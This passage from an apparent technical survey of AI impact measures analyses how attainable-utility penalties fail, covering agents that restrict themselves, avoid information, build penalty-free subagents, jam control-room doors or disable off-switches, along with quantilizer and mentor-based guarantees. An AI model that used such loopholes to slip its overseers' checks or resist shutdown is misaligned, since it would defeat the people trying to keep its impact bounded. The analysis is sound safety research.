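Now suppose the robot can, without using up a turn, block itself from moving south for the next $n$ turns, where $n$ is more than 30. To reach the red button it would have to go to the column above it, wait for the block to end and then take three steps south. Its attainable utility on the red button therefore falls at once from $p\gamma^7$ to $p\gamma^{n+3}$, and it receives a penalty for that. But on the way to the blue button, its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one, so the walk has no penalty. The total is

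$$\text{block, then short route: } r\gamma^8-p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{n+3}).$$

With $\gamma=0.8$, $r=4$, $p=1$ and $n=31$, the figures are as follows.

| Plan | Reward | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Long route | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Block south, then short route | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The robot would accept a loss of almost 0.4 in exchange for the ability to block itself from going south. It blocks the move because the penalty counts what it could do, whether or not it would do it. The robot has no interest in the red button and would never have gone south, so unlike someone who throws away their cigarettes, it isn't trying to resist a temptation.

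Armstrong's sums don't discount later penalties. If they did, the short route's penalty would fall to about 0.31, which is still more than the 0.21 for the block.

Armstrong concludes that blocking beats both routes, without restricting the discount factor. This is too general for blocks of more than 30 turns. With $\gamma=0.99$, a 31-turn block has a penalty of about 0.22, compared with only 0.08 for the short route, so the robot would just walk. The result holds for a 31-turn block when $\gamma$ is below about 0.91. But the robot doesn't need such a long block. On a straight walk with Armstrong's distances, twelve turns are enough to remove the penalty for every step. The saving compared with the unblocked short route is then

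$$2(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)-(\gamma^7-\gamma^{15})=\gamma^3(1-\gamma^4)^2(2+\gamma^4),$$

multiplied by $p$. This is positive for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the argument works for any discount factor if the robot can choose how long to block itself.

The motive remains under the other baselines. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, the comparison robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the real robot receives a penalty of $p|\gamma^7-\gamma^n|$ whenever it is $n$ steps away. The real robot would therefore gain by making sure it could never reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

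Armstrong objects to this kind of inconsistency because it makes an agent exploitable. Somebody could charge the robot for blocking its southward moves and give it nothing else in return. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni denies that rationality requires a person to be a single decision-maker over time. He treats a person's present and later selves as separate decision-makers with different evidence, who may need to coordinate as two people would. The earlier self can make commitments that influence the later one, or refuse an offer that might lead to exploitation. If that is right, inconsistency isn't irrational in itself. A designer has a more practical reason to worry about Armstrong's robot, which lowered its penalty by 0.39 without changing its route past the red button.

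### How the theorem and the example fit together

Theorem 4 compares the value of one plan at two times, while Armstrong's example compares two plans at the same time. If we count all discounting from the start, the robot values the short route at 0.07 both before it sets out and halfway along. It values blocking and then walking at 0.46 at both times, since the past penalty for the block stays in the total. The robot's value for each plan stays the same, and it still chooses to restrict itself.

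The two results also use different versions of AUP. The 2018 definition doesn't discount, so distance from a button matters less. But it defines attainable utility as a maximum over the agent's later actions, and Theorem 4 doesn't limit what the agent may do to change those actions.

An agent with stable evaluations may even gain by staying ignorant. Suppose a robot gets 0.3 from pulling an unlabelled lever, which is equally likely to unlock a door or jam it. Unlocking the door raises the attainable utility of an auxiliary goal from 0.5 to 0.9, and jamming it lowers that utility to 0.1. If the robot doesn't know which will happen, the expected value is still 0.5, so the penalty is zero. If it first reads a note on the back of the lever that states the effect, the penalty is 0.4 either way. With a budget of 1, pulling the lever is therefore worth 0.3 if the robot hasn't read the note and −0.1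 if it has. The robot leaves the note unread, and would give up some utility to have someone remove it. An ordinary utility maximiser would never give up utility to avoid free information, because it could always ignore it.

### Dependence on the agent's own actions

In a second post, Armstrong considered two possible causes of the self-restriction. One was the stepwise baseline, which changes at every turn and so might make the agent's goal unstable. The other was the maximum over the agent's own policies in the definition of attainable utility. He concluded that the maximum was the cause.

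To show this, he wrote the penalty as a function

$$f(\mu,\mathcal A,s_t,s'_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the environment, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions available to the agent, $s_t$ is its state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, nothing the agent does affects $s'_t$. With the stepwise baseline, $s'_t$ follows from the previous state $s_{t-1}$. If $f$ doesn't depend on $\mathcal A$, the penalty is therefore an ordinary reward function of the current state, or of the current and previous states. An agent that maximises such a reward has nothing to gain by removing its own actions. The changing baseline is harmless in this respect, but the dependence on $\mathcal A$ is not.

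Rohin Shah, who reviewed the first post for a newsletter on AI alignment, replied that AUP produces a reward based on states, and that such rewards typically lead to consistent agents. This result doesn't apply to the example because the block is outside the formal environment. If the designer adds a variable to the state that records whether the robot can go south, the result applies again. But the penalty then depends on that variable, which Shah also considers undesirable.

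Armstrong makes the same construction in his second post but doesn't find it very reassuring. He defines a new state in which moving south has the same effect as standing still, instead of removing "south" from the set of actions. The set of actions never changes, so the agent is technically consistent, but it moves into a state where it can do less. In the example above, the robot would still choose the plan worth 0.46 over the one worth 0.07. The only difference is that the block now counts as an ordinary move.

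Both descriptions are correct, and choosing between them doesn't help a designer prevent the behaviour. The designer could instead calculate the penalty as if the robot were unrestricted. The penalty for the short route would then be 0.60 with or without blocking. But shutdown also restricts the agent's actions, so if the calculation ignored all restrictions, the agent would no longer be penalized for preventing shutdown. The designer would have to ignore only the restrictions that the agent imposes on itself, which means deciding who caused each restriction.

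Another remedy that follows from Armstrong's diagnosis is to measure something that doesn't depend on the agent's abilities, such as the number of intact vases. This removes the motive for self-restriction but gives up the main idea of AUP, since the agent could gather power without a penalty as long as it left the vases alone. Relative reachability wouldn't help either, because it measures which states the agent could reach and how quickly, which also depends on the agent's actions.

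A small budget partly protects against an agent restricting its own later actions. Giving up every action outside its plan could reduce the agent's attainable utilities almost as much as being switched off. With a total attainable utility of 0.8 and a budget of 0.5, the scaled penalty could be as high as 1.6, which is enough to rule this out. But restrictions that remove only the options responsible for later penalties, such as blocking one direction for twelve turns, incur a much smaller penalty.

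### When self-restriction is welcome

Turner agreed with Armstrong that the other baselines have the same problem, but added that self-restriction is sometimes good. For example, an agent might limit its later capabilities by gaining specialised power instead of general power, and its designers would want that.

Suppose a robot can improve itself for a task in one of two ways. A general improvement makes the task worth 0.8, but it also helps with most other goals, so its scaled penalty is 0.9. A tool that fits only this task makes the task worth 0.7, with a scaled penalty of 0.1. Subtracting the penalties gives −0.1 for the general improvement and 0.6 for the tool, so the robot chooses the tool. This agrees with Turner's 2018 prediction that an AUP agent would make only the minimal improvements its task requires.

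The specialised tool and the blocked direction both lower the penalty by reducing what the robot could do for other goals. A robot with the specialised tool stays less powerful than one with the general improvement, but Armstrong's robot can go south again when the block runs out. If it had used the blocked turns to get something more useful than a blue button, it could then use that object for any goal. Whether the penalty covers this recovery depends on how far ahead the penalty is calculated when the robot first blocks itself.

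## Do the guarantees survive if the agent builds another agent?

Armstrong's robot lowered its penalty by blocking some of its own later moves. An agent that can build a second agent has a more flexible way to lower its penalty, because the second can act while the first stays idle. The second agent is usually called a subagent, even if it is more capable than its builder.

Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) lists as a desired property that the penalty for creating a high-impact successor should match the penalty for having the same impact directly. It marks AUP as satisfying this because the penalty doesn't depend on who is to blame for an effect, but it gives no proof.

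This argument works for many successors. If a robot starts a machine that will turn the whole warehouse into paperclips, the robot will be able to achieve very little of any other goal, and AUP penalises it for that loss when it starts the machine. But AUP counts only changes in the first agent's ability, whoever causes them. A successor may therefore become very powerful without any penalty to its builder, as long as the builder could still attain exactly what it could before.

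### A busy subagent and an idle agent

Armstrong examined this possibility in a series of posts in February 2020, and *Subagents and impact measures* collects the results. His first counterexample, in *Appendix*, is a gridworld with a long corridor. The robot earns its reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Devices in alcoves along the corridor permanently give any robot the ability to teleport, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that the robot can't reach without teleporting.

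The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. If it moves closer or further away, its attainable utility on the red button changes, and it receives a penalty. With a large enough penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter, as its designers intended.

Now suppose parts for a subagent are within reach. The robot can assemble them without changing its distance from the teleporter, so it receives no penalty. It then stays idle while the subagent walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This is better for the robot whenever walking would take more than about three turns longer than building.

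*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* generalises the example. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, in a world without chance. The stepwise inaction baseline is

$$s'_t=T(s_{t-1},\varnothing).$$

If the agent's last action was ∅, the actual state is also $s_t=T(s_{t-1},\varnothing)$, which is identical to $s'_t$, so $d(s_t;s'_t)=0$. This holds for any distance measure $d$ that puts every state at distance zero from itself. Once the subagent exists, the first agent can therefore avoid all further penalties by staying idle, whatever the subagent does.

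This is possible because the null action incurs no penalty, a property most of the earlier proofs rely on. Under Turner's final utility function, idling also cancels past penalties, so a robot that idles while its subagent works scores its plan by $u_A$ alone.

### What a rollout adds

A commenter on the post objected that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, with or without subagents. The fair test is therefore a baseline with inaction rollouts. Let $s_t^{(j)}$ be the state after $j$ further idle steps from $s_t$, and let $s_t'^{(j)}$ be the same for $s'_t$. The penalty becomes

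$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\,d\bigl(s_t^{(j)};\,s_t'^{(j)}\bigr).$$

Suppose the agent completes the subagent at step $c$ and idles from then on. The agent then actually takes the idle steps in the rollout, so $s_c^{(j)}=s_{c+j}$. The penalty for completing the subagent compares the actual future with one in which the agent never completed it. This is equivalent to an inaction baseline that starts at step $c$, as Armstrong and the commenter agreed.

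The claim that a subagent defeats every measure therefore holds only without rollouts. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the subagent's later effects, but all at once, and this penalty can be much smaller than the total for acting itself. In the earlier red-light example, an agent that drove and stopped for the pedestrian scored −0.2 because it received two penalties. If it instead lets a subagent drive, and the subagent will stop at the light, the rollout contains no collision and the trip scores the full 0.8. The subagent behaves well in this example, but the reduction in penalty doesn't depend on that.

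The commenter suggested choosing auxiliary goals that any subagent would affect, such as reaching any state other than the starting one. Armstrong replied that using a subagent must incur a larger penalty than doing the task without one. The suggested goal doesn't ensure this, since a robot that puts a crate on a shelf itself also leaves the starting state.

### Measures that refer to the agent

Under the full inaction baseline, $s'_t$ doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so idling now doesn't make the two states equal. The result then depends on whether the measure is indexical, Armstrong's term for a measure that refers to the agent itself.

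His own earlier proposal, known as twenty billion questions, isn't indexical. It compares the expected values of a very large number of variables $X_i$, which can be written as

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|\mathbb E[X_i\mid s_t]-\mathbb E[X_i\mid s'_t]\bigr|.$$

This formula does not refer to any agent. If a subagent moves a crate, the variables change by the same amount as if the first agent had moved it, so the penalty is the same. The agent therefore can't avoid the penalty by building a subagent, but the inaction baseline still has its other problems, such as the agent returning a rescued vase to the belt.

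Attainable utility is indexical, because it is a maximum over the first agent's own policies. Let $v_k(s,[\pi,\rho])$ be the expected score on auxiliary goal $k$ if the first agent follows policy $\pi$ and the subagent follows $\rho$. The subagent's program $\sigma$ determines how it responds to the first agent, so $\rho=\sigma(\pi)$. If $V_k(s'_t)$ is the attainable utility in the baseline state, the first agent's excess power is

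$$P_k=\max_{\pi}v_k\bigl(s_t,[\pi,\sigma(\pi)]\bigr)-V_k(s'_t).$$

The excess power of the pair allows any combination of policies:

$$P_k^{\text{pair}}=\max_{\pi,\rho}v_k\bigl(s_t,[\pi,\rho]\bigr)-V_k(s'_t)\ \ge\ P_k.$$

The inequality holds because the second maximum includes every combination in the first. The designer wants to limit $P_k^{\text{pair}}$ but measures only $P_k$.

If the measure penalises only losses of ability, as relative reachability does, this is harmless. The pair has at least as much ability as the first agent, so its loss can't be greater. If the measure penalises gains, the inequality points the wrong way, and a small $P_k$ is consistent with a very large $P_k^{\text{pair}}$. One limit remains. The policy $\pi$ that the first agent actually follows can't do better than the best one, so

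$$v_k\bigl(s_t,[\pi,\sigma(\pi)]\bigr)-V_k(s'_t)\le P_k.$$

The penalty still limits how far the two agents actually fulfil an auxiliary goal, but not how far they could fulfil it. In the corridor, if the red-button goal counts a press by any robot, the subagent must not press the red button but may learn to teleport. AUP penalises both gains and losses in the ability to fulfil auxiliary goals, but only its limit on losses still applies to the two agents together.

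| Type of measure | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline, without rollouts? | Under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't refer to the agent | Yes | No |
| Refers to the agent, penalises lost ability | Yes | No |
| Refers to the agent, penalises gained ability | Yes | Mostly |

Armstrong concludes that this undermines the spirit of AUP far more than that of relative reachability, since AUP was meant to stop the agent from gaining power. But penalising only losses doesn't solve the problem, since it leaves the agent free to disable its off-switch.

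### The gap in numbers

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, each with weight ⅓, and could attain 0.3 on each. The budget is 0.5. The robot can do its task alone, for a value of 0.4 and a scaled penalty of 0.3, or build a much more capable subagent that does the task for a value of 0.9. The subagent's program ensures that the first robot would still attain 0.3 on any auxiliary goal it pursued.

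| | Without the subagent | With the subagent |
|---|---|---|
| First robot's attainable utility on each goal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The pair's attainable utility on each goal | 0.3 | 0.9 |

AUP uses the first row, so the penalty for the subagent is zero. The robot scores 0.9 with the subagent and 0.1 without it. A penalty based on the second row would be 0.6 before scaling and 1.2 after, so the rule on scaled penalties above 1 would exclude the subagent.

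The example works only if the subagent's ordinary work doesn't fulfil any auxiliary goal beyond 0.3. Otherwise, the idle robot's attainable utility for that goal would also exceed 0.3. This condition is easy to satisfy with three goals. In Turner's full definition, though, the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, including some that the subagent's work fulfils. If that work lets the first agent observe a result it couldn't have brought about as reliably alone, at least one attainable utility must change. But as with the "no free attainable utility" theorem, the resulting penalty isn't guaranteed to be large.

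### Whether the agent can build it without a penalty

*In theory* gives a conditional proof that creating the subagent can be free. It uses the penalty

$$\sum_{R}\bigl|Q_R(s,a)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $Q_R$ is the attainable utility for the auxiliary reward $R$. Armstrong assumes that the agent can create the subagent in one action, that the subagent can observe the agent's policy, and that it can take itself apart without a trace. The subagent does this if the first agent starts to pursue an auxiliary reward. So in the hypothetical future that defines $Q_R$, where the agent does pursue $R$, the subagent disappears, and $Q_R$ is the same as if the agent had idled for a turn. Every term in the sum is zero. In the actual future, the first agent never pursues $R$, and the subagent stays.

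The proof is valid under these assumptions, but the second one is demanding. A commenter objected that the usual formalism keeps an agent's reasoning separate from its environment, so it doesn't cover a subagent that reads its builder's reasoning. Armstrong answered that the subagent could react to whether its builder moves. That works when pursuing an auxiliary reward requires moving at once, as in his gridworlds, but the subagent can't distinguish an idle builder from one whose best plan for $R$ begins with waiting.

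Armstrong also argues that the subagent needn't take itself apart. If it could either help or hinder the first agent on a given goal, some behaviour in between should leave the first agent's attainable utility for that goal unchanged. A subagent that kept attainable utilities only roughly unchanged would still be worth building if its penalty were lower than that of any other useful plan. Since few ordinary actions allow such fine control over so many attainable utilities, he expects the penalty itself to give the agent a reason to build a subagent.

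How far this extends beyond gridworlds is a matter of judgement. Armstrong argues that a superintelligent agent should usually find such a subagent, because nobody has proved them impossible. He says the construction process is the part of his argument most open to criticism. His examples show that AUP sometimes penalises a successor less than it should, but they don't establish how often a real agent could exploit this.

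### What remains of the earlier theorems

The earlier theorems remain true when a subagent exists. The first agent still never takes an action with a scaled penalty above 1, but this no longer limits what the two agents can do together.

The shutdown result loses most of its value for the same reason. A small enough budget stops an agent from disabling its own switch. But suppose people may switch off the subagent, and the first agent's attainable utilities are the same whether or not the subagent is running. The subagent then gains by disabling its own switch, and because the penalty is zero, no budget is small enough to prevent this. The first agent may accept its own shutdown while its subagent continues the work. Turner noted in 2018 that an AUP agent's operations don't necessarily stop when the agent does, and left open whether this is a problem in practice.

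Giving the subagent the same goal doesn't help. Armstrong points out that his subagent already has the first agent's goal, including the penalty, but the penalty still refers to the first agent's power. Some later theorems cover successors by assuming that they inherit the agent's values. For an AUP agent, inheriting values would have to mean that each successor's penalty measures the successor's own abilities, and even then the penalties would leave out what the agents could do together.

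### Proposed repairs

The direct fix is to measure the abilities of the agent and its subagent together. The designer must then specify what counts as a subagent, which Armstrong thinks may be impossible. He compares a robot programmed to roll straight past a button with a boulder that does the same. The two are equally effective as tools, but we can ask what the robot could do with a different program, a question that makes little sense for the boulder. Counting the abilities of everything in the environment would avoid the need to identify subagents, but it would also count people's abilities and give the agent a reason to restrain them.

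Turner's response in February 2020 was to drop the separate auxiliary goals and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal $R$. He reasoned that an agent can't secretly become better at $R$ if $R$ is what the penalty measures. After several revisions, the penalty was

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \mathbb E\,V_R(s_a)-\mathbb E\,V_R(s_\varnothing)\bigr)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)},$$

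where $V_R$ is the attainable value of $R$, and $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ are the states after acting and after idling. The denominator is the loss from idling for one turn. It keeps the penalty substantial even when a very capable agent's attainable value hardly changes.

Armstrong replied that the agent could still build a subagent in stages. A subagent that is ready this turn but waits one turn is worth as much as one that is ready next turn and starts at once. Continuing to build therefore needn't raise $V_R$ above what it would be after a pause, and the penalty is zero. Once the subagent is at work, the first agent's best action is to do nothing, and the denominator is also zero. Turner's rule for a zero denominator is to do nothing, which is already the agent's best action.

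Turner largely accepted the objection and wondered whether another design would avoid it. He had a conditional guarantee for the new penalty. If every catastrophic plan has a penalty at least, say, ten times that of the most impactful reasonable plan, designers can start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent becomes useful, without reaching a catastrophe. But a catastrophic plan that uses a subagent may have almost no penalty, and then the condition fails.

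Another suggestion was to use the best action for each auxiliary goal as that goal's baseline. Its proposer described this as a stepwise baseline in which no time passes during inaction. Armstrong answered that such a baseline would distort comparisons for rewards that vary with time and wouldn't prevent the agent from creating a subagent. Doing nothing could also incur a penalty. If the agent could still disable its switch, letting a person shut it down would count as a loss compared with the best action for almost every goal. The agent would then have an incentive to survive, as it does under the current-state baseline.

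A baseline that uses a random action has a weakness similar to the original's. Its proposer conceded that an agent with many actions could arrange for most of them to leave the subagent free to pursue the main goal. None of these repairs came with a proof that it limits what an agent and its subagent can do together.

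## Why do the remaining guarantees say only that a normal agent would not act so?

Each repair to the subagent problem addressed a loophole that somebody had already found, but in 2018 Turner wanted a penalty that people could trust without first listing every way it could fail. *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls this desired property robustness, and it also requires the penalty to be substantial for every objectively impactful action. Turner proved one theorem that bears on robustness. For the rest, he relied on a rule that compares the agent with an ordinary maximiser, and several later safety theorems make a similar comparison.

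### What Theorem 1 leaves open

By Theorem 1, the "no free attainable utility" theorem, no action changes the attainable utility of the agent's own goal alone:

$$Q_{u_A}(h,a)\neq Q_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)\ \Longrightarrow\ Q_u(h,a)\neq Q_u(h,\varnothing)\ \text{ for some } u\neq u_A.$$

Turner argues that a helpful action must make some high-scoring observation more likely, so the action also helps other goals that reward this observation. The argument has a gap, because the action may also raise the chance of an observation that scores badly on such a goal, and the two effects may cancel. The earlier proof avoids this gap by scaling down the agent's own goal.

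The scaled-down goal may change by only a billionth as much, so the theorem sets no lower limit on the penalty. Turner's full definition does set one, because the agent's own goal is itself among the computable goals. For a plan of one action,

$$P\ \ge\ 2^{-\ell(u_A)}\,\bigl|Q_{u_A}(h,a)-Q_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

If the shortest program for the goal has 100 bits and the action raises that goal's attainable utility from 0.2 to 0.9, this lower bound is about $5\times10^{-31}$. With an impact budget of 0.001, the scaled penalty might be only $5\times10^{-28}$.

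Turner acknowledges that the theorem doesn't ensure robustness, and adds an informal argument. If people judge an action impactful for reasons that don't depend on complicated human values, those reasons are probably simple. Many other simple goals should then be affected too, so the penalty should be large. This is plausible for ordinary actions, but an agent may look for exceptions. One tactic on Turner's list, observational wireheading, uses a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it suitable observations. Suppose the agent gains enough power to raise every auxiliary goal from 0.5 to 0.9, but the device would always show it observations worth 0.5. The agent then incurs no penalty for gaining this power and can use it freely for its own goal.

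### Intent verification

Turner answers such tactics with intent verification. He noticed that each tactic seems to include a step that does nothing for the agent's own goal. For example, an ordinary maximiser wouldn't build the deceptive display, because it has no penalty to avoid.

To state the rule, let $T$ be the end of the epoch and define

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a)=\max_\pi \mathbb E\bigl[u_A(h_{1:T})\mid h,a,\pi\bigr],$$

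where $h_{1:T}$ is the whole history up to $T$. This is the best score that the agent could expect on its own goal after action $a$ if it ignored the impact penalty. A non-null action passes the test only if

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a)>Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,\varnothing).$$

Any other non-null action receives the prohibitive scaled penalty of 1.01.

Suppose a robot has two steps left in the epoch and needs one of them for a plan worth 0.6. It could use the other to jam the control-room door, for a scaled penalty of 0.1. If it leaves the door alone, the people inside will react to the plan, adding 0.5 to the penalty.

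| What the people would do | Own goal attainable after jamming the door | Own goal attainable after idling | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| React after the plan has succeeded | 0.6 | 0.6 | Fails |
| Stop the plan half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 | Passes |

In the first case, jamming the door is pure *ex ante* offsetting, and the rule prevents it. In the second case, jamming the door also keeps people from stopping the robot. An ordinary maximiser would jam it for that reason, so the rule allows it. The AUP penalty doesn't prevent it either, because the plan scores $0.6-0.1=0.5$ with the door jammed and $0.3-0.5=-0.2$ without.

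The guarantee against clinginess works the same way. The robot is not allowed to lock up a neighbour merely because she would move out after the wall comes down. But if she might delay the work by standing in front of the wall, locking her up helps with the task and so passes the test.

The rule therefore removes behaviour that only the penalty would motivate. It relies on the penalty to prevent any dangerous behaviour of an ordinary maximiser, such as disabling an off-switch or gathering resources. Turner lists as an open question whether some bad behaviour suits both the penalised and the unpenalised agent and so escapes both safeguards. The jammed door is an example of such behaviour.

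Intent verification may also allow an agent to build a subagent, since an ordinary maximiser would often build one. But an ordinary maximiser would have no reason to write the part of the program that keeps the first agent's attainable utilities constant, so that part could fail the check if the agent writes the program line by line. Similarly, a self-improvement that works only while the agent is maximising its penalised utility might not incur the AUP penalty, but Turner doesn't think it would pass intent verification.

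### Idle time and large actions

The test is stricter than it looks, because an agent with time to spare usually loses nothing by idling for a step. Suppose a robot has 100 steps left and needs three to put a crate on a shelf, which earns a score of 1 whenever it happens. If the robot idles now, it can still shelve the crate later and score 1, so lifting the crate now fails the test. The robot may start only when three steps remain, because idling would then make the task impossible.

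In practice, waiting usually carries some risk, and even a tiny risk is enough for useful work to pass. But then the result depends on tiny differences in the agent's forecasts. Replacing "greater than" with "at least" would let the robot start early, but it would also allow the purely preparatory step in the first row of the table. Turner admits his version may be too strict, but he prefers that to one that is too lax.

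The rule excludes a timer whose only purpose is to postpone an effect until the penalty no longer covers it. But an agent can also delay its impact by waiting, which is the null action and always passes. The gardening robot, for example, put off planting its bamboo until the last day of the epoch. If it loses nothing by waiting, intent verification even forbids it to plant earlier, since on any earlier day it could do equally well by planting the next day.

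The test also depends on how finely the designer divides the agent's actions. If "lock up the neighbour" and "start the drill" are separate actions, the rule can reject the first and allow the second. If the agent can choose both as a single action, the combination passes because the drilling makes it useful.

When an agent can take such large actions, Turner suggests considering only the actions that are best, or nearly best, for its own goal. He describes this as following the optimal plan until it becomes too impactful. Suppose idling leaves an attainable score of 0.5, and the agent has three other options.

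| Action | Own goal attainable | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Work fast and break a vase | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| Work fast and lock up the neighbour | 0.88 | 0.3 |
| Work carefully | 0.80 | 0.2 |

The original test allows all three options. If only the best action qualifies, the agent may work fast and break the vase, but the penalty of 1.2 prevents that, so it does nothing. If actions within 0.1 of the best also qualify, the test again allows both the careful option and locking up the neighbour. After penalties, the careful option scores 0.60 and locking up the neighbour scores 0.58. The agent chooses the careful option only because of the penalty, since intent verification allows both.

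Turner didn't prove that the rule prevents *ex ante* offsetting, clinginess or delayed impact, and he called its wider effect on robustness speculative. He relied on the rule because he considered it the most promising way to reach a formal argument against all the known failures.

### The general form

Intent verification limits a designed agent by reference to a normal one. Many safety theorems have the same structure. Let $\pi$ be the designed agent, $\pi_0$ the reference agent and $X$ an event. The guarantee is

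$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(X)\ \le\ f\bigl(\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_0}(X)\bigr),$$

where $f(p)$ is small when $p$ is small enough. If the reference agent rarely does $X$, the designed agent rarely does it either. If the reference agent often does $X$, nothing follows. Lemma 4, on agents that already leave their off-switch alone, has this form with the unpenalised maximiser as the reference.

This kind of guarantee is attractive because nobody has to define harm. A proof of the inequality for every event $X$ also covers the events that people would call harmful, including ones nobody has thought of. The designer needs to know only that the reference agent rarely causes harmful events.

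### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, has a particularly simple bound of this kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), uses the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$, which might describe how human traders choose their plans. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the best ones up to a total base probability of $q$, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With $q=0.01$, it picks at random from the best 1% of what the traders would do.

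The bound takes two lines to derive. A plan $a$ in the top group has probability $\gamma(a)/q$, and every other plan has probability zero. No plan is therefore more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, and adding up over any set $H$ of harmful plans gives

$$\Pr(H)\ \le\ \frac{\gamma(H)}{q}.$$

If one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash and $q$ is 0.01, the probability that the quantilizer causes a crash is at most one in ten thousand. The probability reaches this limit if every crash-causing plan is in the top 1%, which is possible if crashes are profitable for whoever causes them.

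The same factor limits expected harm if harm is never negative, but not if harm is counted net of benefits. Suppose half the base plans do one unit of good and the other half do one unit of harm, so the average net harm is zero. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ might choose only from the harmful half, and its average net harm would then be 1.

The bound weakens if the agent quantilizes again at every step. If any single step can cause the harm, with a base probability of one in a million each time, the limit grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the harm requires a particular combination of $k$ steps, each of them may become 100 times as likely, so the limit grows by a factor of $100^k$.

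| Number of steps | Limit if any one step can cause the harm | Limit if the harm needs all the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 (no protection) |
| 10,000 | 1 (no protection) | 1 (no protection) |

Three steps are enough to lose all protection. If traders take each step with a probability of 1%, they take all three once in a million attempts, which is the base probability of the whole combination in the last column. If each step is also the most profitable choice at the time, the quantilizer takes all three every time.

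A designer can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once, over complete plans. The factor is then 100 however long the plan is. But the agent is only as good as the best 1% of complete human plans, whereas repeated selection could combine the best 1% of choices at every step.

### A theorem about a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a guarantee that lasts for the agent's whole lifetime. A mentor, such as a person, can choose actions for the agent. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and updates them as it observes more. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic because it includes more models.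 The agent lets the mentor choose if every option has a worst-case value of zero, and sometimes when it thinks the mentor might do better.

The theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. It assumes that the agent's models include all those that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, that the true world $\mu$ is one of them, and that a program can check for $E$ within a corresponding limit. The rewards that the agent actually receives must also stay above some positive number. Then

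$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\bigr]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight of the true model. The constant $c_E$ is the relative weight of a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true model until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. The mentor may still cause $E$.

The proof has four steps.

1. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight. The weight of $\mu_E$ remains $c_E$ times that of $\mu$.
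2. The weight of the true model is unlikely to fall far. The probability that it ever drops to $1/c$ of its initial value is at most $1/c$.
3. If the weight of $\mu_E$ is greater than $1-\beta$, the agent can't reach its threshold without including $\mu_E$.
4. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers an action with a positive worst-case value, or asks the mentor if there is none.

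Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, so their product is 0.00001. With $\beta=0.95$, the theorem gives no protection, because the right-hand side is far below zero. A 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999999$. Letting the mentor act alone for a while helps, since the true model's weight should rise as the agent watches, but it doesn't change $c_E$, which is smaller for events that take a longer program to describe.

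The agent treats every unprecedented event this way, good or bad, so nobody has to describe the catastrophe. If the mentor would never cause it, and the agent doesn't cause it first, it never happens. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero.

A corollary called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" applies the theorem to actions that the mentor has no chance of taking. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent never takes such an action approaches 1. However, the mentor's probability must be exactly zero, so the corollary doesn't cover an action that a person takes by mistake once in a billion times.

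The agent's behavior can also differ from the mentor's over many actions, even if the mentor might have taken each one. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns ½. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer judging whether the choices came from a fair coin or a slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure that they didn't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made all of them.

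This result is compatible with the theorem if the mentor takes the last step. The theorem applies here because the observer's becoming 99% sure is itself an unprecedented event, which a program can easily check for by counting heads. But the theorem limits only what the agent does first. The agent can choose heads until one more would convince the observer, and a mentor who would rarely cause the event alone may then complete it with a later flip that happens to come up heads.

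### When the agent has to learn the reference

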